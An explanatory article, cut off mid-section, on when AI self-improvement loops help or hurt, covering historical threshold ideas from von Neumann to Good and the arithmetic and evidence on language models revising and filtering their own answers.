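# Capability thresholds for AI self-improvement loops

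## Self-improvement loops and two kinds of threshold

A self-improvement loop is a cycle in which an AI system produces something, judges it, and changes itself or its output accordingly. The loop can be as small as a chatbot correcting its own draft or as large as a company using its models to help design the next generation. Most current examples involve large language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and respond to requests in words or code. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

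These loops matter because they could improve performance without more human labour, and because some forecasts of very fast AI progress depend on them. But they do not always work, and some raise the scores of strong models while lowering those of weak ones. Researchers have therefore asked how capable a model must be before a loop improves it, and whether a model above that level keeps improving or soon stops.

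### The four steps

Every self-improvement loop has the same four steps. The system first produces an answer, a batch of training examples, a piece of software or a plan for an experiment. A verifier, which may be the model itself, another model, a program or a person, then judges the product. The system makes a change based on the verdict, and the next cycle begins from the changed state. A verifier that approves bad work and rejects good work will make the system worse.

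Definitions of self-improvement differ in how much they require. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires autonomy and continuity. Autonomy means that nobody labels or corrects data while the loop runs, although teacher models and automatic tests may take part. Continuity means that each round builds on and amplifies the results of earlier rounds. This definition therefore requires cumulative progress. The broader definition, which also includes loops that fail, is more useful here because whether progress accumulates is a question for experiments.

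### What a loop can change

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model's first attempt sorts the list and returns the element just past the halfway point. That works for lists of odd length, but for 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 instead of 2.5.

A loop can change the answer. The model rereads its code, or runs it on a few short lists, finds the error and adds a rule for lists of even length. The user gets a better function, but the model is unchanged, and the next user who asks may well get the original mistake.

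A loop can change the model's weights. The model writes many versions of the median function, along with solutions to thousands of other problems. A verifier selects the outputs that look right, and a training program adjusts the weights to make similar outputs more likely. The improvement then carries over to later requests, but so do the effects of any errors in the verifier's judgments. If the model is its own verifier and cannot distinguish the faulty function from the correct one, training can entrench the fault.

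A loop can also change the harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory, skills and code around a model whose weights stay fixed. After the trouble with the median, the system might add a script that tests every new function on an empty list, a list of odd length and a list of even length. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues built a loop in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) in which this surrounding code rewrites itself with a model's help. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang divide what a loop can change more finely in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026), into prompt and context, memory and skills, weights, and the code that directs the model.

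Finally, a loop can change the research that produces the system's successor. Here the median function is at most one item in a test. AI systems propose a training method, run experiments on it and help to build a new model, which then takes over the research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, so no single program has to rewrite itself.

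### Four outcomes

A loop can make a system worse, leave its performance unchanged, improve it for a while, or improve it by growing amounts. For each case, the table gives an invented series of scores out of 100 on a programming test.

| Outcome | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation | 60 | 57 | 55 | 54 | 53 |
| No change | 60 | 61 | 60 | 59 | 60 |
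| A gain that levels off | 60 | 68 | 72 | 74 | 75 |
| Compounding | 60 | 61 | 63 | 67 | 75 |

"No change" has to allow for noise. On a fresh test of 100 problems, chance alone can easily move a score of 60 by five points, so a small rise or fall after one round is weak evidence of a real change.

The loops in the bottom two rows reach the same score, but their gains come in opposite order. The loop that levels off gains 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, while the compounding loop gains 1, 2, 4 and 8. Comparing only the starting and final scores would show no difference between them, and after the first round the loop that levels off would look stronger. If the patterns held for one more round, the scores would be 75.5 and 91. The compounding loop would then need another 32 points to continue its pattern, but only 9 would remain on the test. Any test with a maximum score will eventually hide compounding,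 so open-ended measures such as the speed of research are better for detecting it.

### Capability threshold and feedback threshold

Two numbers describe the improving series, the first round's gain, *g*, and the ratio of each gain to the one before it, *r*. In the loop that levels off, *g* is 8 and *r* is one half. When *r* is constant and between 0 and 1, the total gain approaches *g*/(1 − *r*), which is 16 points here, so this loop never passes 76. In the compounding loop, *g* is only 1, but *r* is 2.

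The capability threshold concerns *g*. Base capability is how well a model does a task before the loop starts. The capability threshold is the level of base capability below which a given loop produces either no gain or a loss. This threshold depends on the loop and the task. For example, a model might be capable enough to improve its code by running it against tests, but not by only rereading it.

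The feedback threshold is the value of *r*, the strength of feedback, above which each cycle's gain is larger than the last. In this simple arithmetic, the threshold is *r* = 1.

A system can be well above the capability threshold and still far below the feedback threshold. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, illustrates this with an optimising compiler, a program that turns source code into faster machine instructions. Applying the compiler to its own source code might make it 20% more efficient. A second application might add 3%, which is 0.15 times the first gain, and after a few more the gain is zero. The gains stop because the new compiler runs faster but still applies the same optimisations, which it has already applied to itself.

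The same thing happens with the median function. Once the harness includes a script that tests lists of even length, adding it again has no benefit. The script catches mistakes but doesn't make the model better at inventing new scripts. Yampolskiy cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for this, non-recursive optimisation, in which one component improves a different one. Recursive self-improvement requires a system that improves its own ability to improve. Buying more memory chips would not qualify, but designing a faster kind of memory could.

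The research loop is the most likely to compound, because it produces a more capable AI system that can do the next round of research. This makes strong feedback possible but not guaranteed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes growing AI participation in research from a sustained loop, and notes that improving one component does not necessarily improve general research ability.

People use "recursive self-improvement" for both situations, which causes much confusion. In a 2026 note, METR, an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, observes that some people apply the phrase whenever AI capabilities feed back into AI development at all, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for growth that needs no human help. METR's researchers avoid it as a technical term and ask how strong the feedback is. They add that an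 acceleration could fade if data, computing power or experiments became a bottleneck. In the terms above, *r* can rise above 1 and later fall below it.

### Origins of the idea

The mathematician John von Neumann described a threshold of this kind at a symposium in September 1948, in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He returned to it in lectures in December 1949, published in 1966 in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He studied automata, machines that follow fixed rules, and in particular those that assemble other machines from a supply of loose parts.

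Two observations seemed equally obvious to him, but they conflicted. A machine that builds another must contain a full description of it and the means to carry out that description, so each generation should be simpler than its parent. Yet living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and their descendants have become more complicated over evolutionary time.

His solution was a design in which one component builds whatever machine a set of instructions describes, and another copies the instructions. A controller runs the builder, then the copier, and puts the copied instructions inside the new machine. The whole assembly reproduces when it is given instructions for building itself. The builder does not have to store a description of everything it will ever make, because the instructions supply the description.

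Von Neumann concluded from this that "complication", by which he meant a machine's potential to do things, degenerates below some critical size, so smaller machines can make only machines simpler than themselves. Above that size, a machine can make others at least as complex as itself, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of elementary parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate and no adequate definition of complication.

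His account allows for both thresholds. Below the critical size, every act of construction brings a loss, much as a loop does below its capability threshold. Above it, growth is possible but not guaranteed, since a machine that only made exact copies of itself would have passed the critical size without improving anything. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later formalized the idea and proved that generation is degenerative in most cases and that a threshold exists. The proof applies to a model of self-reproduction and does not give a threshold value for any AI system.

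Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that the threshold also applies to language models. They have no single measure of a model's complexity, so they say a system crosses the threshold when it can form, access and use a sufficiently complete description of whatever it is improving. They judge that current models cannot do this, and point to how quickly most self-improvement loops level off. The levelling off is weak evidence for their threshold, because unreliable judging could also cause it. So could model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on generated data, which they treat as an independent cause.

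Von Neumann also saw the difficulty with the judging step. In the discussion after his 1948 lecture, he remarked that one machine can check another for errors, but then nothing checks the machine doing the checking. His partial remedy was to have three machines compare results after every operation and follow the majority. A machine that errs once in 10 billion operations will make about 100 errors on a problem that needs a trillion. With three such machines, the chance of failure on the whole problem drops to about one in 33 million, assuming they err independently. But three answers from the same language model may share the same mistake, and a vote will then confirm it.

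Turing (1950) came closer to describing the feedback threshold. He compared minds to atomic piles, which were early nuclear reactors. A neutron entering a pile from outside sets off a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below a critical size, but in a larger pile it can grow until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", since an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a few were supercritical and might turn one idea into a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be made supercritical too.

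The arithmetic is the same as for *r*. If each idea prompts 0.9 further ideas on average, one idea leads to a total of ten, counting itself, and the chain ends. At 1.1, the expected number grows with every step. Turing's comparison therefore shows how a subcritical system can respond productively to every prompt without ever starting a self-sustaining chain. He offered it as a suggestive picture and said it was not a convincing argument.

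The British statistician I. J. Good tried several times to identify the decisive point. Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, suggested that machines would probably reach the boundary of human intellect once they could do their own programming. By 2023 GPT-4 could rewrite code that called it, but it remained well short of people in much intellectual work. In a lecture, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He also thought that no mechanical brain would be very useful until it was near the critical size, which would leave people little time to adapt. Language models have proved useful without a sudden transition of this kind.

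The best-known version is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good held that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The definition guarantees the first improvement, but an explosion also requires a premise about later improvements. Yampolskiy reports one from the philosopher David Chalmers, the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design the next generation. If every generation is 10% better than the last, a starting level of 100 rises to 110, 121 and 133, and the gains grow. But if each step is harder than the one before, improvement may stop after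 a few generations.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, drew a related distinction. If people can build an AI equal to a human, that AI could build another equal to itself, but it doesn't logically follow that either could improve without limit. Experience up to that point was discouraging, since the learning programs AM and Eurisko had worked well at first and then stalled. Hall still leaned towards the possibility of open-ended improvement, because the scientific community as a whole seemed to achieve it even though individual people did not. If so, the feedback that matters may occur across a research system and not be visible in any one member.

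Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, was more specific about what a self-improving program would need. In a September 1966 passage reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, he listed a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving and some ability to recognise an improvement. He wrote that programs of the time could improve only much simpler programs, but that once they had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". He called this point a threshold and said it was hard to tell how near it was. Like Good, he inferred rapid growth from the ability to improve, without a separate argument about the strength of feedback. Researchers can now directly test whether a model recognises an improvement by giving it an answer and a revision of that answer, and counting how often it prefers the better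 one.

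## When a round of self-checking raises accuracy

A model that sometimes recognises an improvement will also sometimes mistake a good answer for a bad one. Whether a round of self-checking raises accuracy depends on how often each happens and on how many good and bad answers there were at the start. It also depends on how the system uses the model's judgment. In revision, the model rewrites its answer and the new version replaces the old. In filtering, the model produces many answers and the system keeps only those the verifier accepts.

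### Revising an answer

Take a model that answers a share *p* of questions correctly. The fix rate, *F*, is the share of its wrong answers that a revision makes right. The break rate, *B*, is the share of its right answers that a revision makes wrong. After one round, the correct answers are the right ones that survived plus the wrong ones that the model fixed:

new accuracy = *p*(1 − *B*) + (1 − *p*)*F*

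Accuracy therefore changes by (1 − *p*)*F* − *pB*, which is positive only if *p* is below *F*/(*F* + *B*).

A model that fixes wrong answers at twice the rate it spoils right ones can still lose accuracy. Suppose *F* is 0.10 and *B* is 0.05. If the model starts with an accuracy of 0.75 on 2,000 questions, it has 1,500 right answers and 500 wrong ones. It spoils 75 and fixes 50, so accuracy falls to 0.7375. If it starts at 0.50, it spoils 50 and fixes 100, so accuracy rises to 0.525. The break-even point is 0.10/0.15, or about 0.667.

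Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced this split between keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. Reitich (2026) derived the break-even condition in *Correction and Corruption* and credits Liu and Meng with reaching it independently. Reitich also shows that the scores before and after revision can leave the fix rate unknown. In one published test, GPT-4's score on 200 school maths problems fell from 191 to 183 after it revised its answers. It may have changed eight right answers to wrong ones and fixed none of its nine errors, or changed 17 and fixed all nine, so the fix rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

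Scoring can also make self-checking look more effective than it is. Software usually marks an answer it cannot read as wrong, so a revision that only restates the same answer in a readable form counts as a fix. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separates these format repairs from real changes of answer.

### Repeating the revision

If *F* and *B* stay constant across rounds, each round multiplies the distance between current accuracy and the break-even point by 1 − *F* − *B*. With the rates above, that factor is 0.85.

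| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.738 | 0.727 | 0.718 | 0.704 | 0.683 | 0.667 |
| 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.546 | 0.564 | 0.593 | 0.634 | 0.667 |

Both models end up at the same accuracy. The factor 0.85 is the *r* of the previous section, the ratio of each gain to the one before. For the second model, the first gain, *g*, is 0.025, so the total gain is *g*/(1 − *r*) = 0.167, which raises its accuracy from 0.50 to 0.667. Since neither *F* nor *B* can be negative, *r* can never exceed 1, so revision at fixed rates never compounds.

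Gains still shrink each round when the system has oracle labels, which are true answers used to identify which of its outputs are wrong. The system then leaves every right answer alone, so *B* is zero and the limit on accuracy is 100%. But a model that starts at 75% accuracy and fixes a tenth of its errors each round gains 2.5 percentage points, then 2.25, then about 2, because fewer errors are left to fix.

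Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived and tested this limit in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They gave Llama 3 8B, a small open model, sets of starting answers with accuracies from 0 to 100%, and repeated revision brought every set to the same final accuracy. The two rates stayed nearly constant over the rounds. The model had access only to its latest answer, which makes constant rates more plausible than in a system that retains earlier attempts.

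The rates could change from round to round, because the easy errors get fixed first and the fragile right answers break first. Reitich tested a related shortcut, measuring two successive operations separately and multiplying the results to predict their combined effect. The prediction was close on average, but when Reitich pooled all the task types, it missed the final accuracy on pairs of linear equations by 12 percentage points. The limit *F*/(*F* + *B*) is therefore a good guide to where a loop's accuracy is heading, but it is not reliable for any particular kind of question.

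### Why the more accurate model loses

In the worked example, revision harmed the better model and helped the worse one. This follows from the formula, since revision helps only if *F*/*B* exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*), the number of right answers for each wrong one. Reitich points out that this number is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. A model with 95% accuracy that breaks more than one in 19 of its right answers will therefore lose accuracy even if it fixes every error. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, a study of 29 models, Zhang (2026) draws the same conclusion about reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly.

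Fixed rates thus produce a maximum base capability for useful revision, the reverse of a capability threshold. A minimum can exist only if the rates themselves improve with capability, and they have to improve fast enough to keep up with *p*/(1 − *p*). Consider three invented models:

| Model | Accuracy | Fix rate | Break rate | *F*/*B* | *F*/*B* needed | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
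| Weak | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.475 |
| Strong, somewhat better at revising | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 3 | 0.725 |
| Strong, much better at revising | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 3 | 0.785 |

The second model fixes errors at four times the rate of the first, but a round of self-checking still lowers its accuracy. Only the third model, which also leaves its correct answers unchanged, improves in the way people expect when they say a loop needs a strong model.

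The rates may not improve in this way. A stronger model's remaining errors are probably the harder ones, and in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) the most accurate model fixed the smallest share of its errors. The rates also depend on the task and the prompt. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found the least breakage on a logic task where answers are easy to check. In 2024 experiments by Yang and colleagues, a prompt that urged the model to look for mistakes raised both rates. Any threshold for revision therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, task and prompt.

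Revising only the answers the model flags as doubtful can make a gain in accuracy more likely. The fix rate is then the share of wrong answers the model flags, times the share of those it repairs. The break rate is the share of right answers it flags, times the share of those it damages. Chen and colleagues derive how selective the flagging must be. Suppose the model repairs 40% of the wrong answers it revises and damages half of the right ones. At an initial accuracy of 0.50, it must flag wrong answers more than 1.25 times as often as right ones to raise accuracy. At 0.75, it must flag them more than 3.75 times as often. Revising every answer is equivalent to flagging right and wrong answers equally often, so it would lower accuracy in both cases.

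### Filtering answers

Filtering needs only the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since nothing gets rewritten. Suppose the verifier accepts a share *a* of correct answers and a share *b* of wrong ones. The accuracy of the answers that the system keeps is

kept accuracy = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The accuracy of the accepted answers exceeds the base accuracy *p* only if the verifier accepts correct answers at a higher rate (*a*) than wrong ones (*b*). This condition doesn't depend on *p*, so even a slightly higher rate improves the average accuracy of any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

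The gain in accuracy from self-checking can vary widely between models. Suppose one model has an accuracy of 0.30 and accepts 80% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it keeps 240 correct and 350 wrong, so accuracy among the kept answers is about 0.41, a gain of almost 11 percentage points. A weaker model has an accuracy of 0.08 and accepts 55% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. It keeps 44 correct and 460 wrong, so accuracy among its kept answers is about 0.087, a gain of less than one percentage point.

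Poor judgment and a shortage of correct answers both limit the weaker model here. With the stronger model's acceptance rates, it would reach an accuracy of 0.122, a gain of 4 points. The stronger model would gain only 2 points with the weaker model's acceptance rates. A model's overall accuracy as a judge doesn't show these effects. The weaker model could be right 92% of the time by rejecting every answer it produced, but that would leave the system with no answers to use.

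Asking the verifier again does not always help. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a single call to one of eight AI judges accepted 93.1% of correct answers to competition maths problems and 50.7% of wrong ones. A majority vote over nine calls accepted 95.5% and 53.4%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, so with all problems pooled, the filter became slightly worse. Averaged problem by problem, the vote made almost no difference. Von Neumann's majority vote is weaker when errors are not independent, and here a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges.

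Pooled acceptance rates can also make a useless verifier look good. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. A verifier accepts 80% of answers to easy questions and 20% of answers to hard ones, without distinguishing right from wrong within either group. Overall, it accepts 74% of correct answers and 26% of wrong ones, and accuracy rises from 0.50 before filtering to 0.74 among the answers it keeps. This gain comes entirely from discarding a larger share of the answers to hard questions. A model trained on the remaining answers would see mostly easy questions, and the answers within each group would be no more accurate than before.

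### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by comparing answers to the same question. Its generation-verification gap is the average quality of a model's answers after filtering or reweighting them by a verifier's scores, minus the average quality before. Reweighting makes high-scoring answers more likely, and filtering is the special case where each weight is 1 or 0. The verifier can be the same model or a different one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses a similar measure, "verifier gain", for systems that keep generating answers until the verifier accepts one.

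The size of the gap depends on how much room the model has to improve. A model that is right 99% of the time cannot have a gap above 0.01, however good the verifier. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the distance from the current average quality to the maximum and averages the results over all questions. For simplicity, the next table treats all questions as equally hard.

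| Base accuracy | Accepts correct | Accepts wrong | Kept accuracy | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.087 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.122 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.407 | 0.107 | 0.153 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.994 | 0.004 | 0.373 |

The last three rows have the same acceptance rates, but the relative gap grows eightfold, so the gap can grow without better judging. Song and colleagues found that the relative gap rises with model size for some ways of judging. This does not by itself show that larger models are better judges, since the gap could rise because they are right more often. In practice, a stronger model's errors are also harder to spot, which shrinks the gap. Separating the two effects requires the acceptance rates.

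### From better answers to a better model

When a loop changes a model's weights, selecting better answers has to produce a better model. Song and colleagues name three conditions for this. The model's outputs must vary in quality, because there is nothing to select from if every answer is the same. Verification must be informative, so that the gap is positive. And the update must be faithful, meaning the trained model performs about as well as the selected answers.

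The third condition gives a simple bound. If the trained model's average quality differs from that of the selected answers by at most some update error, then

improvement ≥ gap − update error

If the update error is at most 0.02, the model with a gap of 0.107 will gain at least 0.087. The weakest model in the table has a gap of 0.007, so it could gain a little or lose as much as 0.013. Its judgments were slightly better than chance, and the filtered answers were better than the unfiltered ones, but imperfect training could cancel that improvement.

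A capability threshold can arise in this way even if stronger models are no better at judging answers. With acceptance rates fixed at 0.80 and 0.50, the gap exceeds 0.02 only when base accuracy is between about 3.5% and 94.5%. Below that range there are too few correct answers to find, and above it there are too few wrong ones to remove. The bound guarantees a gain inside the range but does not prove a loss outside it. Song and colleagues report that the update error is often small. It can even raise the model's score, as when training teaches the model to present its answers in the format the test requires. They saw this in two of their models, which scored higher after training than the filtered answers did.

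*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) reports a much sharper threshold for a simple classifier that learns to sort items into two classes from filtered, machine-generated labels. With unlimited data, the classifier labels every item correctly if more than half of the labels that survive the filter are correct, and every item incorrectly if fewer than half are. In the notation used here, the generator's accuracy must exceed *b*/(*a* + *b*). That threshold is 0.50 without a filter, and about 0.385 with a filter that accepts 0.80 of correct labels and 0.50 of incorrect ones. If the generator's accuracy were 0.35, the same filter would raise the share of correct labels to 0.46, and the classifier would still get every item wrong.

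The jump depends on unlimited data and on each question having only one possible wrong answer. When there are many, the errors may be spread among them, and the correct answer can win without a majority. The result is most relevant to systematic mistakes, where a model repeatedly produces and approves the same wrong answer.

Unlike repeated revision, repeated filtering and training could in principle compound for a while. Each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by *a*/*b*. If *a*/*b* stayed at 1.6 and training were exact, a model that started at an accuracy of 0.08 would rise to 0.122, 0.182, 0.263 and 0.363 over four rounds, with gains of about 4, 6, 8 and 10 percentage points. The gains would start to shrink once accuracy passed roughly one half.

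But the ratio is unlikely to stay constant. If a verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and training removes everything it rejects, then the next batch contains only answers that it accepts. Both acceptance rates are then 100% and the gap is zero, so filtering again has no effect, although many of the answers may still be wrong. Song and colleagues found that the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. To improve further, a loop needs judgments that contain new information, either from a verifier that has improved or from a source outside the model.

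## Revising answers without outside feedback

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer using only its own judgement, without being told whether the first answer was right. Early studies reported large gains, but a 2023 re-examination found losses. Tests on newer models mostly find small gains, with large ones where answers are easy to check.

### Self-Refine

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it to address the criticism, for up to four rounds. Worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to make its criticism specific, such as by suggesting a formula to replace a slow loop. Across seven tasks, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gained about 20 percentage points on average.

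Revision helped most on tasks where quality is a matter of preference. When judges compared GPT-4's dialogue replies before and after revision, they chose the revised reply 74.6% of the time. On school maths problems, revision added nothing for GPT-3.5 and 0.2 points each for ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models rarely noticed their errors, and in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in maths rose to five points or more.

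Each round of revision also added less than the one before. When the task was to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and then 49.7. The gains were 11.3, 6.4 and 3.0 points, so *r*, the ratio of each gain to the previous one, was about one half.

Madaan and colleagues also tried Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model. It could write first drafts but could not reliably produce feedback in the required format. Even when the researchers supplied correct feedback, it often repeated its old answer or made up a conversation. This is a capability threshold for following a multi-step procedure rather than for judging answers. Madaan and colleagues suspected that Vicuna's training on conversations was the cause. If so, different training might have got it over the threshold without making it better at the tasks themselves.

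### Losses without oracle labels

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues ran two rounds of revision on four models. In each round, the model reviewed its answer and answered the question again. They tested GPT-3.5 on full sets of school maths problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and the other models on 200 of each. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

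| Model | Maths, before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Common sense, before | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Every model was less accurate after revising its answers without outside feedback. On 100 questions that required combining several facts, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 26% to 25% and GPT-4's fell from 49% to 43%.

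After two rounds of revising its maths answers, GPT-3.5 had kept its original answer on 74.7% of the problems, and its accuracy had fallen by 1.2 points. It had therefore changed right answers to wrong ones on between 1.2% and about 13% of the problems. On the common-sense questions, it must have changed about half of its right answers to wrong ones in the first round. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options there often look relevant, so asking a model to find problems with its answer can push it towards one of them.

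The totals also suggest that, given the same review prompt, a stronger model is better than a weaker one at leaving right answers alone. Llama 2 went from 124 right answers in maths to 87 in the first round, so it changed at least 37 of its right answers, or 30%, to wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo went from 183 to 176, so even if it fixed all 17 of its errors, it spoiled at most 24 right answers, or 13%. It still lost accuracy because it had so few errors to fix. Some of Llama 2's loss came from the wording of the prompt, since a milder version reduced its first-round loss from 18.5 points to 4.

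Papers on two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, had reported large gains on the same kinds of question. Both methods used oracle labels (the correct answers) to decide when to stop revising, so they never changed a right answer. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Learning that an option is wrong helps considerably in a multiple-choice test because it leaves fewer to choose from. GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% in maths, fixing four of its nine errors.

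Another problem with the earlier work was the number of model calls it used. Revising an answer takes several calls, which could instead produce independent answers for a majority vote. Huang and colleagues compared voting with a debate in which copies of one model criticise each other's answers. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. With six responses, debate reached 83.2% and voting 85.3%. With nine, debate reached 83.0% and voting 88.2%.

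Self-Refine did better in a comparison of this kind. People preferred ChatGPT's refined output to each of four unrefined samples. But one of its largest gains came partly from an incomplete instruction. The task was to write text using 20 to 30 given words, and the first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, while the feedback step checked for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, the unrevised output covered 81.8% of the words. Revision lowered that to 75.1%.

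*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) replies to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, arguing that instructions such as "find the problem" bias a model towards changing its answer. With neutral wording and no randomness in the output, every model tested became more accurate. In the earlier paper, however, Huang and colleagues had also tried neutral prompts without randomness on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and both lost accuracy, so wording explains only part of the loss.

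### Which methods and models gain

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods on seven sets of questions. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 86.5% to 91.7% on school maths and from 75.1% to 81.8% on competition maths. Reflexion without its external tools lowered the same scores by 19 and 10 points. Asking the models to reason step by step without revising their answers raised the school maths score to 92.0% but lowered the competition score.

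The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A starting score below that suggests that many first answers were incomplete or unreadable, and that part of the gain came from fixing their format.

CorrectBench also provides fix and break rates for one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model used Chain-of-Verification, writing questions to test its draft and answering them before revising. The last two columns apply the break-even condition to these rates. The results are approximate because Tie and colleagues measured the rates and the starting accuracies separately.

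| Questions | Accuracy before | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even accuracy | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | 79.6% | +18.8 points |
| Maths word problems (AQUA) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | 81.8% | +0.2 points |
| Combining facts (HotpotQA) | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | 88.6% | +0.2 points |

Claude fixed a larger share of its wrong answers on HotpotQA than on GPQA and changed a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Its predicted gain on HotpotQA is still almost zero because its starting accuracy was high, leaving few wrong answers to fix. If a study reports only accuracy, readers can mistake this ceiling effect for an inability to self-correct.

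Tie and colleagues found that self-correction helped DeepSeek-V3 little, which they attribute to correction habits the model had already acquired in training. Its starting accuracy was 95% in school maths and 92% in programming, so having little room to improve could explain the result equally well.

Models sometimes replace correct answers with wrong ones for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied failures in ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek models in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*. When asked to reconsider, the models wavered between answers even on simple factual questions, and the revision prompt itself biased the result. On complex tasks, the errors resembled human cognitive biases. Repeating the question reduced the problem. Since repetition adds no facts, the models must have been able to give some of the correct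 answers they had abandoned.

### The accuracy-correction paradox

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, three models each answered 500 of the more complex school maths problems and then revised only their wrong answers. The most accurate model fixed the smallest share of its errors, a finding called the accuracy-correction paradox.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Fixed | Fix rate (95% interval) |
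|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 5 | 17% (6–35%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 45 | 27% (20–34%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 | 29% (22–37%) |

The proposed explanation is that stronger models make deeper errors. Arithmetic slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes but only 22% of DeepSeek's, which more often misread the problem or reasoned badly. But the models classified their own mistakes, and the strongest made only 30. The interval for its fix rate overlaps both of the others, so the data are compatible with no difference in fix rates.

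The experiment also didn't measure how often revision breaks right answers, because nobody asked the models to revise them. DeepSeek had 470 right answers and fixed five errors, so its overall accuracy would fall if it broke more than about 1% of those right answers. GPT-3.5 could break almost 14% of its right answers before its accuracy fell. If DeepSeek had fixed errors at GPT-3.5's rate, it would have fixed eight, and its limit would have been 1.7%. The number of right answers at risk affects this limit far more than the paradox does.

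Noticing an error and fixing it were also only loosely related. Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 10% of its wrong answers when asked whether they were wrong, but it fixed 29% when told to check and correct its work. It apparently solved some problems again from scratch without identifying the mistake.

### Which tasks benefit

Stav and colleagues tested five newer models on several kinds of task. In their logic task, SAT, a model must find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a formula, which is hard to do but easy to check. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions. The paper reports outcomes as shares of all questions, which the table converts into fix and break rates for three of the models.

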